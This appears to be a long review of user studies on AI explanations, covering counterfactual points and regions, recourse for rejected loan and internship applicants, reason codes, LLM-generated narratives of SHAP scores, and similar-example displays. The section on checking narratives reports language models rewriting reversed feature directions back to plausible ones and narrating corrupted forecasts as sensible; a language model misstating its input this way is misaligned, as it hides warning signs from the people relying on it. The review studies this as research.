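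VanNostrand and colleagues compared counterfactual points and regions in a study of 252 people, who imagined that a lender's model had rejected their applications. Each person saw either points or regions, presented as a table of numbers, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions about which change would most likely lead to approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application would be most likely to lead to rejection if it changed slightly.

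| | Regions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (out of 12) | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 2.2 | 1.3 |

This is by far the largest difference in how well people understood a model among these studies of counterfactuals. The form of the explanation had no clear effect on understanding, although people with number lines finished the questions in about 6 minutes and people with sentences in about 8. Written answers suggest that points caused trouble because some people relied on closeness, which does not guarantee approval. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged a new application by whether it seemed close to the point.

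However, participants had the explanation in front of them as they answered, and the questions favored regions over single points, because people can check whether a new application falls inside a region and see which feature lies nearest to an edge. The experiment therefore shows that people can use the extra information in a region, but not that it gives them a better lasting understanding of the model. It also had no group without explanations.

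### Ranges in a test without the explanation in view

In a study of house prices published in April 2026, Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 online participants to no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less.

In the first block, participants saw the details of 20 houses with the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, then estimated each price. Compared with no explanation, the average errors changed as follows, in standardised units:

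| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the control group. But it beat the point group by just 0.041, and Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the explanation types. One format can be significantly better than the control, and another narrowly not, without the first being reliably better than the second. Yet they write in their abstract that the results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other formats. The abstract also calls the design within-subjects, which would mean every participant tried every format, but according to the methods section, each person was assigned to one group.

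In the second block, participants saw 20 new houses without the AI's prediction and estimated both the real price and what the AI would predict. They saw the AI's answer and the explanation only afterwards. No explanation format improved either estimate. This helps in interpreting the large effect in the loan study. People can use a range while they are looking at it, but there is little sign that they understand the model's behavior any better afterwards.

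In the last block, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the control group, but the other two groups did not. The difference disappeared in the half of the trials where the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then let the AI estimate most of the prices.

Röber and colleagues treat these choices as a sign of trust, but relying on the AI more often doesn't necessarily mean relying on it at the right times. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI more often probably improved the average estimate. Simply telling people that the AI was good at this task might have done the same. To show that intervals improved people's judgment, the researchers would have needed to vary the AI's accuracy and find that people chose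 it when it was accurate and avoided it when it was not. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish whether the extra trust was warranted.

### Letting people generate their own

Another way to give users more information is to show several point counterfactuals instead of one. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which showing several led to better understanding than showing one. A natural next step is to let users generate as many as they like and choose which features may change.

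Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested counterfactuals in a laboratory with 64 students. They labelled the features A to F and gave them no meaning, so that students couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A, B and C determined the outcome F, while D and E had no effect. Students had 30 minutes to work out these relationships from ten cases, and could request a new set of ten counterfactuals as often as they wanted.

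One group used fixed settings. A second group had sliders that controlled how readily each feature changed and could exclude features. For a third group, the computer moved the sliders at random. Including the third group made it possible to separate the effect of control from the effect of seeing more varied counterfactuals.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
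| Exploration (cases opened plus sets requested) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Understanding test (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, found the task harder and more frustrating, and understood the model no better. They often used the sliders to exclude features, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task. Students probably put some effort into operating the sliders that they could have put into studying the counterfactuals.

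With about 21 students per group, the experiment could detect only large differences. Scores were also fairly high in every group, so control might help more on a harder problem with more features. The comparison shows that control over the counterfactuals did not help, but because every student saw counterfactuals, it does not show whether they would have learned as much from the ten cases alone. The students with fixed settings rated their understanding highest but did no better on the test than the others.

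## Which explanation helps a rejected applicant decide what to change?

Unlike a loan officer, a rejected applicant can't override a prediction she doubts, so she needs to know what to do before she applies again. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the steps that would turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. An explanation meant for recourse should be judged by whether she gets the loan next time and how much time and effort that takes.

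*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to overturn a past one. To contest a rejection based on a missed payment that the lender recorded by mistake, an applicant needs to find that error. Learning that she would have been approved with another $5,000 of income does not help her find it.

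### Lists of reasons and exact targets

In the United States, credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, in practice no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare these reasons, known as reason codes, with counterfactuals. A reason code is a very simple feature-based explanation, which may be just the words "length of residence", with no indication of whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. The list of reasons shows what counted against the applicant, while a counterfactual gives a target that would have been enough for approval.

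Reaching that target can be harder than it looks, because one action may change several features. Suppose the lender's applicant learns that the model would have approved her with a salary of $45,000, so she moves to a new job that pays that much. Her time in her current job falls from two years to zero, so her new score is 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, lower than the 7 that led to her rejection. Another year in her old job would have been enough, even without a pay rise. The counterfactual was accurate, but only if nothing except her salary changed, and it didn't show her that job tenure mattered.

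Lenders also retrain their models, so the requirements for approval may have changed by the time a rejected applicant reapplies. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep.

### Planning courses for rejected interns

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested how well people can act on each kind of explanation. Online participants played career counsellors to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé listed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. Participants read an explanation, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and then picked up to four courses, each adding one star, from a three-semester timetable.

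The student needed to reapply successfully as early as possible because she was struggling to pay her rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents if she succeeded after two semesters and 1 cent if it took three. The model that decided the applications used a weighted sum of the skills, and its inputs did not include the timetable or the rent.

With an "aligned" schedule, participants who followed the feedback directly could get the student accepted in two semesters. With a "misaligned" schedule, following the feedback took three semesters, although a two-semester solution existed.

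For example, a hypothetical student needs 21 more points. Each extra star adds 8 points in statistics, 5 in programming, 3 in calculus and 2 in economics, in proportion to the weights in the experiment's model. Each semester offers one course in each skill, except the first, which has no statistics course.

| Plan | Points gained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two statistics courses, one programming | 21 | accepted after three semesters |
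| One statistics, two programming, one calculus | 21 | accepted after two semesters |
| One course in each skill | 18 | rejected |

The first plan is the closest counterfactual. A counsellor who sees only that plan cannot tell whether programming and calculus could make up for a missing statistics course. A list that ranks statistics first, programming second and calculus third suggests that the other two might, but it doesn't show how much is enough, so the counsellor could also recommend the third plan.

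### What happened in the three experiments

Each experiment compared reason codes (a ranked list of three skills) with one other format, and every participant used both. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the first two experiments had 100 participants each and the third had 102. The table shows the share of students accepted under all schedules and the average number of semesters the accepted plans took.

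| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart of weights | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected a counterfactual to get more students accepted than reason codes, because it sets an explicit target, but they found no clear difference in the first experiment (r = 0.06, where 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Counterfactuals led to much slower plans when schedules were misaligned (r = 0.61) and slightly faster ones when schedules were aligned (r = 0.38).

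Every accepted plan took two or three semesters, so the averages under the misaligned schedule imply that about 10% of accepted plans took two semesters when people saw a counterfactual and about 53% when they saw reason codes. These averages leave out failed plans, which could flatter a format that led people to risk rejection for a quicker plan. That is unlikely to explain the result, because acceptance rates did not differ clearly between the formats under either schedule.

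Participants' written answers suggest why the counterfactual slowed them down. Most people who were given a counterfactual chose almost exactly the courses it implied. Those given reason codes mentioned time more often, and when the schedule was misaligned, many took more courses in the second most important skill instead of waiting for the first. Everyone could see the timetable and knew about the rent. Being given a single prescription seems to have made people focus on meeting the manager's target and give less weight to circumstances they knew about but the algorithm did not take into account.

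This seems to conflict with Lee and Chew's study of stroke assessments, in which counterfactuals made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But the counterfactuals in that study described an alternative to the AI's answer. Here the counterfactual was itself the advice, and participants had nothing to compare it with.

The second experiment added bars to the list to show the model's weights. Acceptance did not clearly change (r = 0.13), and plans under misaligned schedules became somewhat slower (r = 0.27). Some participants saw that one bar was much longer than the others and planned more courses for that skill, even if this meant waiting for the third semester.

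In the third experiment, participants got more students accepted with two counterfactuals than with reason codes (r = 0.51). The researchers also added a "semi-aligned" schedule, in which one counterfactual took two semesters and the other took three. Most people chose the faster one, and their plans averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes (r = 0.44). When both counterfactuals took three semesters, most people still followed one of them, and their plans took much longer than with reason codes (r = 0.75).

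Which format was better in the misaligned case depends on how much a delay matters. If the overall acceptance rates also held for misaligned schedules, 100 students would have fared roughly as follows:

| | Accepted after two semesters | Accepted after three | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactuals | 4 | 84 | 12 |
| Reason codes | 46 | 26 | 28 |

Reason codes are better only if a late acceptance is worth less than about three-quarters of an early one. That may be true for a student facing eviction, but an applicant who can wait would do better with the two counterfactuals.

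Only 26%, 24% and 25% of participants in the three experiments preferred reason codes to the alternative, another case in which preference did not match performance. Those who preferred counterfactuals liked having exact numbers. But when participants were asked which format they preferred, they saw a résumé and both formats without the timetable that had made counterfactuals slow.

The researchers designed the misaligned schedules so that following the counterfactual would take too long. The experiments show that a counterfactual can mislead applicants, but not how often it does. Upadhyay and colleagues consider misalignment the more realistic case, because no model includes everything that matters in a person's life. But many of the omitted factors will not conflict with the counterfactual. The participants were also planning for fictional students, and people whose own rent was at stake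 might have paid more attention to the schedule.

### When a list of reasons leads nowhere

The internship task also suited reason codes unusually well. Students could improve all four skills, and more stars always helped, so nobody could get the direction of change wrong, as Xuan and colleagues saw people do when reading a chart. The list also ranked the weights of a simple linear model, which nearly revealed the whole rule.

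With real credit models, changing one feature may not be enough to get approved. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three lending datasets and checked which changes would win approval for each rejected applicant, excluding impossible ones such as becoming younger. With one dataset and a linear model, 41.0% of rejected applicants could get approved by changing a single feature, and 36.8% only by changing several together. The other 22.2% could not get approved through any possible change.

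Cheon and colleagues then listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each person, as a lender might in a rejection letter. For 77.3% of applicants, changing any one of the four alone would not have reversed the rejection. Much of this was unavoidable, because 59% of applicants had no single feature that would have. But the lists included such a feature for only a little more than half of the applicants who had one. The researchers call this "reasons without recourse". The measure is strict, since a list may still help someone who changes two of its features together.

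An alternative is to rank features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of a person's possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. If an applicant with three loans could reduce them to two, one or none, and the model would approve two of those three options, the score is 2/3. Even a responsive feature can mislead applicants if the list doesn't show whether to raise or lower it. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approved through a change in income only by earning at least 581 less.

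A true explanation can also leave out something the applicant must change when several rules each block the application. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing with too many assets and a home of its own. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be rejected again because of the home.

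A useful explanation must include something the applicant can change from each independent reason for the refusal. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar examined, citing one correct reason was almost never enough when two or more applied. A valid counterfactual avoids this problem by definition, because its changes together reverse the decision. Neither analysis tested how people respond, but both show that the good results for reason codes in the internship task may not carry over to real refusals.

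### Fitting the counterfactual to the person

If a counterfactual fails because it doesn't suit the applicant, one response is to generate a more suitable one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer counterfactuals that reflect how hard they personally find each change. They measured the difficulty of moving from the original application x to a changed version x′ as

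Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight for feature i and rangeᵢ is the span of its values. A larger weight means that the person finds the feature harder to change.

In a pilot with 20 people, the researchers set the same weights for everyone. Participants chose the option that ranked best under these weights in only 36% of cases, partly because they disagreed about which changes were difficult. For example, some would rather change employer than borrow less.

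The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people. In the first interview, they imagined that a lender had rejected them and made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. In the second, they chose between the counterfactual closest by their own weights and the one closest without weights. They picked the personalised one 80.2% of the time.

People also had limits on how much change they would accept. One participant ruled out income rises above 20% because they would require a new job. Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a model that discards any option beyond a person's limits and then picks the one with the lowest weighted difficulty. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices between two acceptable options. However, the researchers developed it from the same study and caution that it may fit those participants too closely.

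The study shows which counterfactual people would rather follow, but it didn't measure whether following it would help them more. Participants never saw a list of reasons or made a plan that could be tested by reapplying. Stated preference is also weak evidence here, because participants in the internship experiments preferred the counterfactuals that slowed them down.

Personal limits could in principle solve the invented student's problem. If she allowed at most one more star in statistics and two in programming, the closest counterfactual would be the two-semester plan. But she would have to work out those limits from the timetable before seeing any advice, because the program's inputs cover skills, not rent or semesters.

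Limiting which features a recommendation may change can also leave the applicant with no workable option. In simulations reported in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), excluding features a person cannot change could make recommendations substantially less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision. Ranking features by how hard they are to change did less harm, but the program still sometimes recommended changing the feature the person least wanted to change.

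Barocas and colleagues also see a privacy problem. To tailor its advice fully, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, and nothing obliges it to use that knowledge in her interest. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals instead. The student could then ask whether the two-semester plan would be enough, and she wouldn't have to explain why she was in a hurry. The limit matters to lenders because an applicant with enough answers could reconstruct the model.

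## Do written narratives work better than bar charts?

People generally prefer narrative explanations, which are written in connected prose, to charts of the same feature scores. In one survey, they also answered some questions about a credit model more accurately with narratives. But the studies that tested these narratives on people did not measure whether they helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The evidence on that comes from studies that used language models in place of people, and from studies of a different kind of prose, which argues for an answer instead of describing a model's scores.

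### Separating prose from counterfactuals

A counterfactual sentence differs from a SHAP bar chart in both content and form, so comparing the two cannot show whether prose helps. A study can test the effect of prose by presenting the same SHAP values as text and as a chart, and the effect of counterfactuals by comparing them with SHAP explanations in the same format.

Several studies presented the same feature scores in different ways. *LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) and *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP charts with narratives based on the same scores. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three charts. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) added narratives to a table of scores.

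VanNostrand and colleagues compared counterfactuals presented as tables, sentences and number lines, and *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) compared tables of counterfactual examples with graphs. One experiment with 280 people varied both the content and the form of the explanations.

| | Chart, table or number line | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Zytek and colleagues; Martens and colleagues; Collaris and colleagues; Lukassen and colleagues; the 280-person experiment | Zytek and colleagues; Martens and colleagues; Lukassen and colleagues; the 280-person experiment |
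| Counterfactuals | VanNostrand and colleagues; *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*; the 280-person experiment | VanNostrand and colleagues; Martens and colleagues (for images); the 280-person experiment |

The form of a counterfactual explanation seems to matter little. VanNostrand and colleagues found that form affected how long people took but had no clear effect on what they understood. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* examines explanations of how sure a model is, rather than what it predicts. People understood the model better with counterfactuals than without them, but about equally well whether they saw tables or graphs. Some of their mistakes came from how they reasoned about the display. For example, they assumed a straight-line trend when the feature was a set of categories, or reasoned from single cases when there was a straight-line trend.

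### How a language model writes the narrative

Developers turn SHAP scores into prose by putting them in a language model's prompt. Zytek and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entries such as "Second floor square feet, 854, 12757.83, 583.0", which list a feature of a house, its value, its contribution to the predicted price and the feature's average value. They asked the models for a simple narrative.

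Longer prompts also specify content and style. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, supplied only the four features with the largest scores. They asked for about ten sentences that showed how the features ranked and in which direction each moved the prediction, and briefly suggested why. Martens and colleagues limited the narrative to eight sentences and asked for a summary at the end.

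For the lender's applicant, a language model might write, "Her income of $40,000 is below average and lowered her score, because people on lower incomes have less to fall back on." The first half restates a bar from the chart, but the language model added the reason in the second half from general knowledge. Neither the SHAP scores nor the lender's rule, which multiplies income by two, contains any such reason. A narrative like this differs from the bar chart in content as well as form, so even a comparison within the top row of the table does not isolate the effect of prose.

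Counterfactual narratives work in a similar way. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025), a small language model receives the original case and the changed one and writes three drafts, which a second model merges into a final version. Both models learned the task from the outputs of a larger model.

For images, Martens and colleagues used software that blurs one part of a picture at a time until the label changes. A classifier had mistaken a lighthouse in one photograph for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. The narrative suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That explanation is a guess, because the blurring shows only that the cloud affected the label.

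### Checking the narrative against its input

Narratives can get simple facts wrong. Martens and colleagues published an example in which a loan applicant's file lists his housing as "rent", but the narrative describes him as living in his own house.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the search for such errors. A second language model reads the narrative and extracts four things for each feature: its rank in importance, the direction of its effect, its value, and any reason the narrative offers. Software then compares the first three with the original table:

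accuracy = claims that match the table / claims extracted

It calculates accuracy separately for ranks, directions and values. If a narrative swaps the two most important of four features, two of the four ranks are wrong, so its rank accuracy falls to 50%.

To test the checker, the researchers generated 60 narratives from SHAP scores they had shuffled among the features. The checker flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that team members had written. Seven of those eight contained a real mistake or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm.

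Four language models given detailed instructions got 96% to 99% of directions and 82% to 93% of ranks right. With brief instructions, they got 77% to 92% of directions and 64% to 80% of ranks right. Even if 98% of directions are right, about 8% of narratives with four features would contain at least one wrong direction, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.98⁴).

The most troubling errors appeared when the researchers reversed every direction in the table, so that, for example, a team's goals lowered its chance of an award. A faithful narrative would have repeated the reversed directions, but the language models changed between 15% and 31% of them back to the originals, depending on the model. In the data on school pupils, this happened most often with past course failures, where the reversed direction was hardest to justify.

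A real prediction model can also learn a nonsensical pattern, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on message headers. On a bar chart, a bar that points the wrong way is a sign that the model is unreliable. A narrative may hide that sign by making the model look more sensible than it is. This may be rare, since the reversed tables were more absurd than most real ones, but it would happen when a warning would be most useful.

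The added reasons are harder to check, because the table contains nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a sentence:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability of the next word, or part of a word, given those before it. When the researchers rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42. It did not rise consistently for the narratives with reversed directions, perhaps because the language models had found plausible-sounding reasons for false claims.

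To check counterfactual narratives, Giorgi and colleagues require the language model to list each feature's old and new values and the two predictions alongside its prose. For the lender's applicant, the list would show income going from $40,000 to $45,000 and the decision from "reject" to "approve". Software compares the list with the real counterfactual. One score counts the features that match, and a stricter one counts only narratives in which every feature matches. These scores reflect the accuracy of the prose only if it agrees with the list, which the software does not test.

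### Preference and convincingness

In a pilot by Zytek and colleagues, 20 people rated narratives and bar charts that presented the same SHAP scores for predictions of house prices and school results. On a five-point scale, they gave narratives 4.55 for clarity and charts 3.57. They gave narratives 3.86 and charts 3.09 for helping them know when to trust the algorithm. Twelve people preferred narratives overall, and four preferred charts. The researchers used the narratives from an earlier experiment that they had rated best, so typical narratives might have done less well. Participants did not have to decide whether any prediction was right.

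Martens and colleagues report that a general audience of 66 people found SHAP narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. These participants saw no charts, so the figure cannot be used to compare narratives with charts. In the published example, participants also learned whether the prediction was right, so they did not have to detect errors themselves.

In the survey on images, GPT-4's narratives were nearly as convincing when they were not based on a test of the classifier. Eighty-two people wrote their own explanations of six misclassified pictures and then read one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had the counterfactual, which came from testing the classifier, people found its narrative at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. When it had only the picture's description and the wrong label, they did so 66.8% of the time.

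Data scientists were more reserved. Of 36 who saw narratives alongside SHAP charts, only 38.9% felt the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the narratives to have that effect on a general audience. Six thought the narratives mostly repeated the chart, and five objected that the narratives contained assumptions that went beyond the facts.

### Do people understand more?

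A fourth survey by Martens and colleagues tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered the same four questions twice, once with narratives and once with SHAP charts.

| Question | Right with narratives | Right with charts |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
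| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (scored as agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The largest difference is the least surprising, because GPT-4 was prompted to end each narrative with a summary, so participants could match one summary with another. Each of the eight questions was also about a different applicant, so each row of the table compares a narrative about one person with a chart about someone else, whose case may have been harder.

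In this survey, 72.1% of respondents favoured narratives for speed, but people took 10.6% longer on average to answer with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the impression that narratives are faster.

The second question is about what a change would do, which SHAP scores do not show. Someone who answered correctly must have relied on something else, such as common sense about credit. The reasons in the narratives may have encouraged people to use common sense, which would give the right answer whenever the model's behavior matched it.

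Collaris and colleagues found the same misreading with charts. They showed predicted house prices to 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree and asked what would happen if a feature's value increased. Ninety-one percent used the SHAP score to predict whether the price would rise or fall. A better chart is unlikely to prevent this mistake, because the mistake is about what the scores mean. A written narrative could warn readers about it, but only if it does more than restate the scores.

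Their study mainly tested whether elaborate charts convey more than plain ones. Each person answered nine questions about each of two charts. A waterfall chart places the bars end to end, leading from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts them on a single line, with positive and negative contributions pointing in opposite directions. Both show that the scores add up to the prediction, whereas readers of an ordinary bar chart have to work that out themselves.

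On first viewing, people did as well with bar charts as with waterfall charts, even on questions about adding scores together. They did worse with force plots, but this difference mostly disappeared among people who had already seen another chart. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots did not clearly improve results. People's experience with AI and with charts made little difference to which chart suited them.

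These results affect the case for narratives because the data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues compared them with force plots, and might have found them less useful next to plain bar charts. But Zytek and colleagues used bar charts, and most of their participants still preferred prose.

### Varying content and form together

The 280-person experiment tested feature scores, if-then rules and counterfactuals, each as a chart or as a bulleted list. Half the participants predicted defendants' risk of reoffending, and the other half predicted people's risk of obesity. Each half was divided into groups of 20, one of which saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Participants selected the features they thought the AI had used, and the researchers counted how many of these appeared in the explanation.

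The content of an explanation mattered more than whether it was presented as text or a chart. On the obesity task, the median share of selected features that matched was 90% with rules, over 50% with feature scores, and about 30% with counterfactuals, which was no better than without an explanation. Format had no clear overall effect, but the better format depended on the type of explanation. On the obesity task, people found more of the listed features when rules and feature scores were presented as text, but they did better with charts for counterfactuals.

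The measure puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The obesity data had 15 features, and in the researchers' illustration the feature-based explanation named five while the counterfactual named two. Someone choosing a feature at random would match the feature-based explanation 33% of the time and the counterfactual 13% of the time. Counterfactuals also don't list the features the model used, so a participant who understood this would have scored badly.

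The results for confidence differed from those of the preference studies. On the obesity task, people whose first answer had differed from the AI's were more confident in their final answer with charts than with text. There was no such effect on the reoffending task, and ratings of trust in the AI did not depend on the form of explanation in either task. These results do not contradict the finding that people like narratives, because the text was a bulleted list full of percentages, which is very different from a story.

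### Narratives in decisions

Lukassen and colleagues tested narratives in tasks closer to real use, but with language models in place of people. A prediction model forecast a household's weekly electricity use for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about the forecasts and also simulated the users, who always received the SHAP scores as numbers too.

| Task | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
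|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how new inputs would change the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from sound data as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was clear. The researchers had altered the household's past consumption to make it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. Anyone who knows that heating uses electricity might have noticed the problem, but the narratives described the odd figures as if they made sense. The simulated users then missed more of the bad forecasts. The small gains in the other rows could be due to chance, but the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

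A further experiment used sham narratives, each written about a different week. Accuracy in judging the forecast's error was 45.0% without a narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the sham. Average confidence, in the same order, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the rise with sham narratives was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

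The implications for people are unclear. The simulated users could already read a table of SHAP scores, so prose that restated the table added little. A loan officer who can't read the table might gain more from the prose but, as the researchers suspect, might also be more easily swayed by fluent writing.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did test people's decisions. Its written explanations do not fit in the two-by-two table, because the language models explained why an answer was right without describing any feature scores. In the first of three experiments, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to infer a missing panel from a pattern of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their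 confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each, and the AI was wrong about four. Students who saw written explanations found the right answer after 13 of 80 AI errors (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. This is limited evidence against fluent explanations because the counts are small and the rate of correcting the AI's errors did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = 0.055). The explanation and probability groups also saw predictions from different models, whose errors may not have been equally easy to notice. Overall accuracy was about the same with every kind of help.

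The third experiment reversed the order. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, and the AI again got four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
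| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Accuracy was clearly and substantially higher with the language model's explanations. The evidence on corrected errors is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits verbal problems better than visual ones, where readers must translate it back into shapes. They add that the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the logic questions, so the probabilities did little to warn students of errors. The explanations also let students check the AI's reasoning against the question, which is what Fok and Weld think an explanation should do. A loan applicant can't check a SHAP narrative this way, so this success is little evidence for or against replacing the lender's bar chart with prose.

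The students with these explanations were the only group to beat the AI, which was right on 60% of the chosen questions. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right more than about 81% of the time, they would do worse than the AI alone, because they would reject right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

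## Do similar examples help because they show where the AI has erred?

Showing a loan officer a similar past borrower, with both the real outcome and the AI's prediction, can help in two ways. Borrower A was almost identical to the applicant and repaid, so perhaps the applicant will too. The officer can also see that the AI was wrong about Borrower A, so it may be wrong about the applicant. If most of the benefit comes from seeing the AI's record, a lender could leave out the borrowers and show only how often the AI has been right about similar applicants.

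### How often the neighbours gave a warning

Participants in the think-aloud study of intuition saw two neighbours with each case, so the AI could have been wrong about both, one or neither. Chen and colleagues published the counts. They also checked the feature-based displays for a comparable warning, which was a "close" score, where the totals for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. The table combines the income and biography tasks.

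| What the explanation showed | Times shown with wrong advice | Times shown with right advice | Right final answers despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong about both neighbours | 23 | 0 | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| AI wrong about one neighbour | 22 | 37 | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| AI right about both neighbours | 33 | 93 | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Close feature scores | 41 | 23 | 9 of 41 (22%) |
| Feature scores clearly on one side | 37 | 107 | 7 of 37 (19%) |

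When the AI's advice was wrong, the AI had also been wrong about both neighbours in 13 of 39 showings on the income task and 10 of 39 on the biographies task. When its advice was right, it had not been wrong about both neighbours in any of the 65 showings per task. Treating a double error as a warning would therefore have raised no false alarms, but it would have missed 55 of the 78 wrong predictions.

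An error on one of the two neighbours did not indicate whether the advice was wrong, because it appeared in 28% of showings both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Some participants still seem to have taken it as a warning. Among those who first answered wrongly and then received right advice, 21 of 27 ended up with the right answer when the AI had been right about both neighbours, compared with 5 of 15 when it had been wrong about one.

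Nearly all of the neighbours' advantage over feature scores came from the double errors. In the other 55 showings with wrong advice, people with neighbours gave the right answer 25% of the time, close to the 21% for people with feature scores. Part of the explanation is that the cases with double errors were easier. Participants working alone had been right in 15 of those 23 showings (65%), compared with 23 of the other 55 (42%). But the difference remains after separating people by their first answer:

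| With wrong advice | Kept a right first answer | Corrected a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong about both neighbours | 13 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Other neighbours | 11 of 23 | 3 of 32 |
| Feature scores | 13 of 31 | 3 of 47 |

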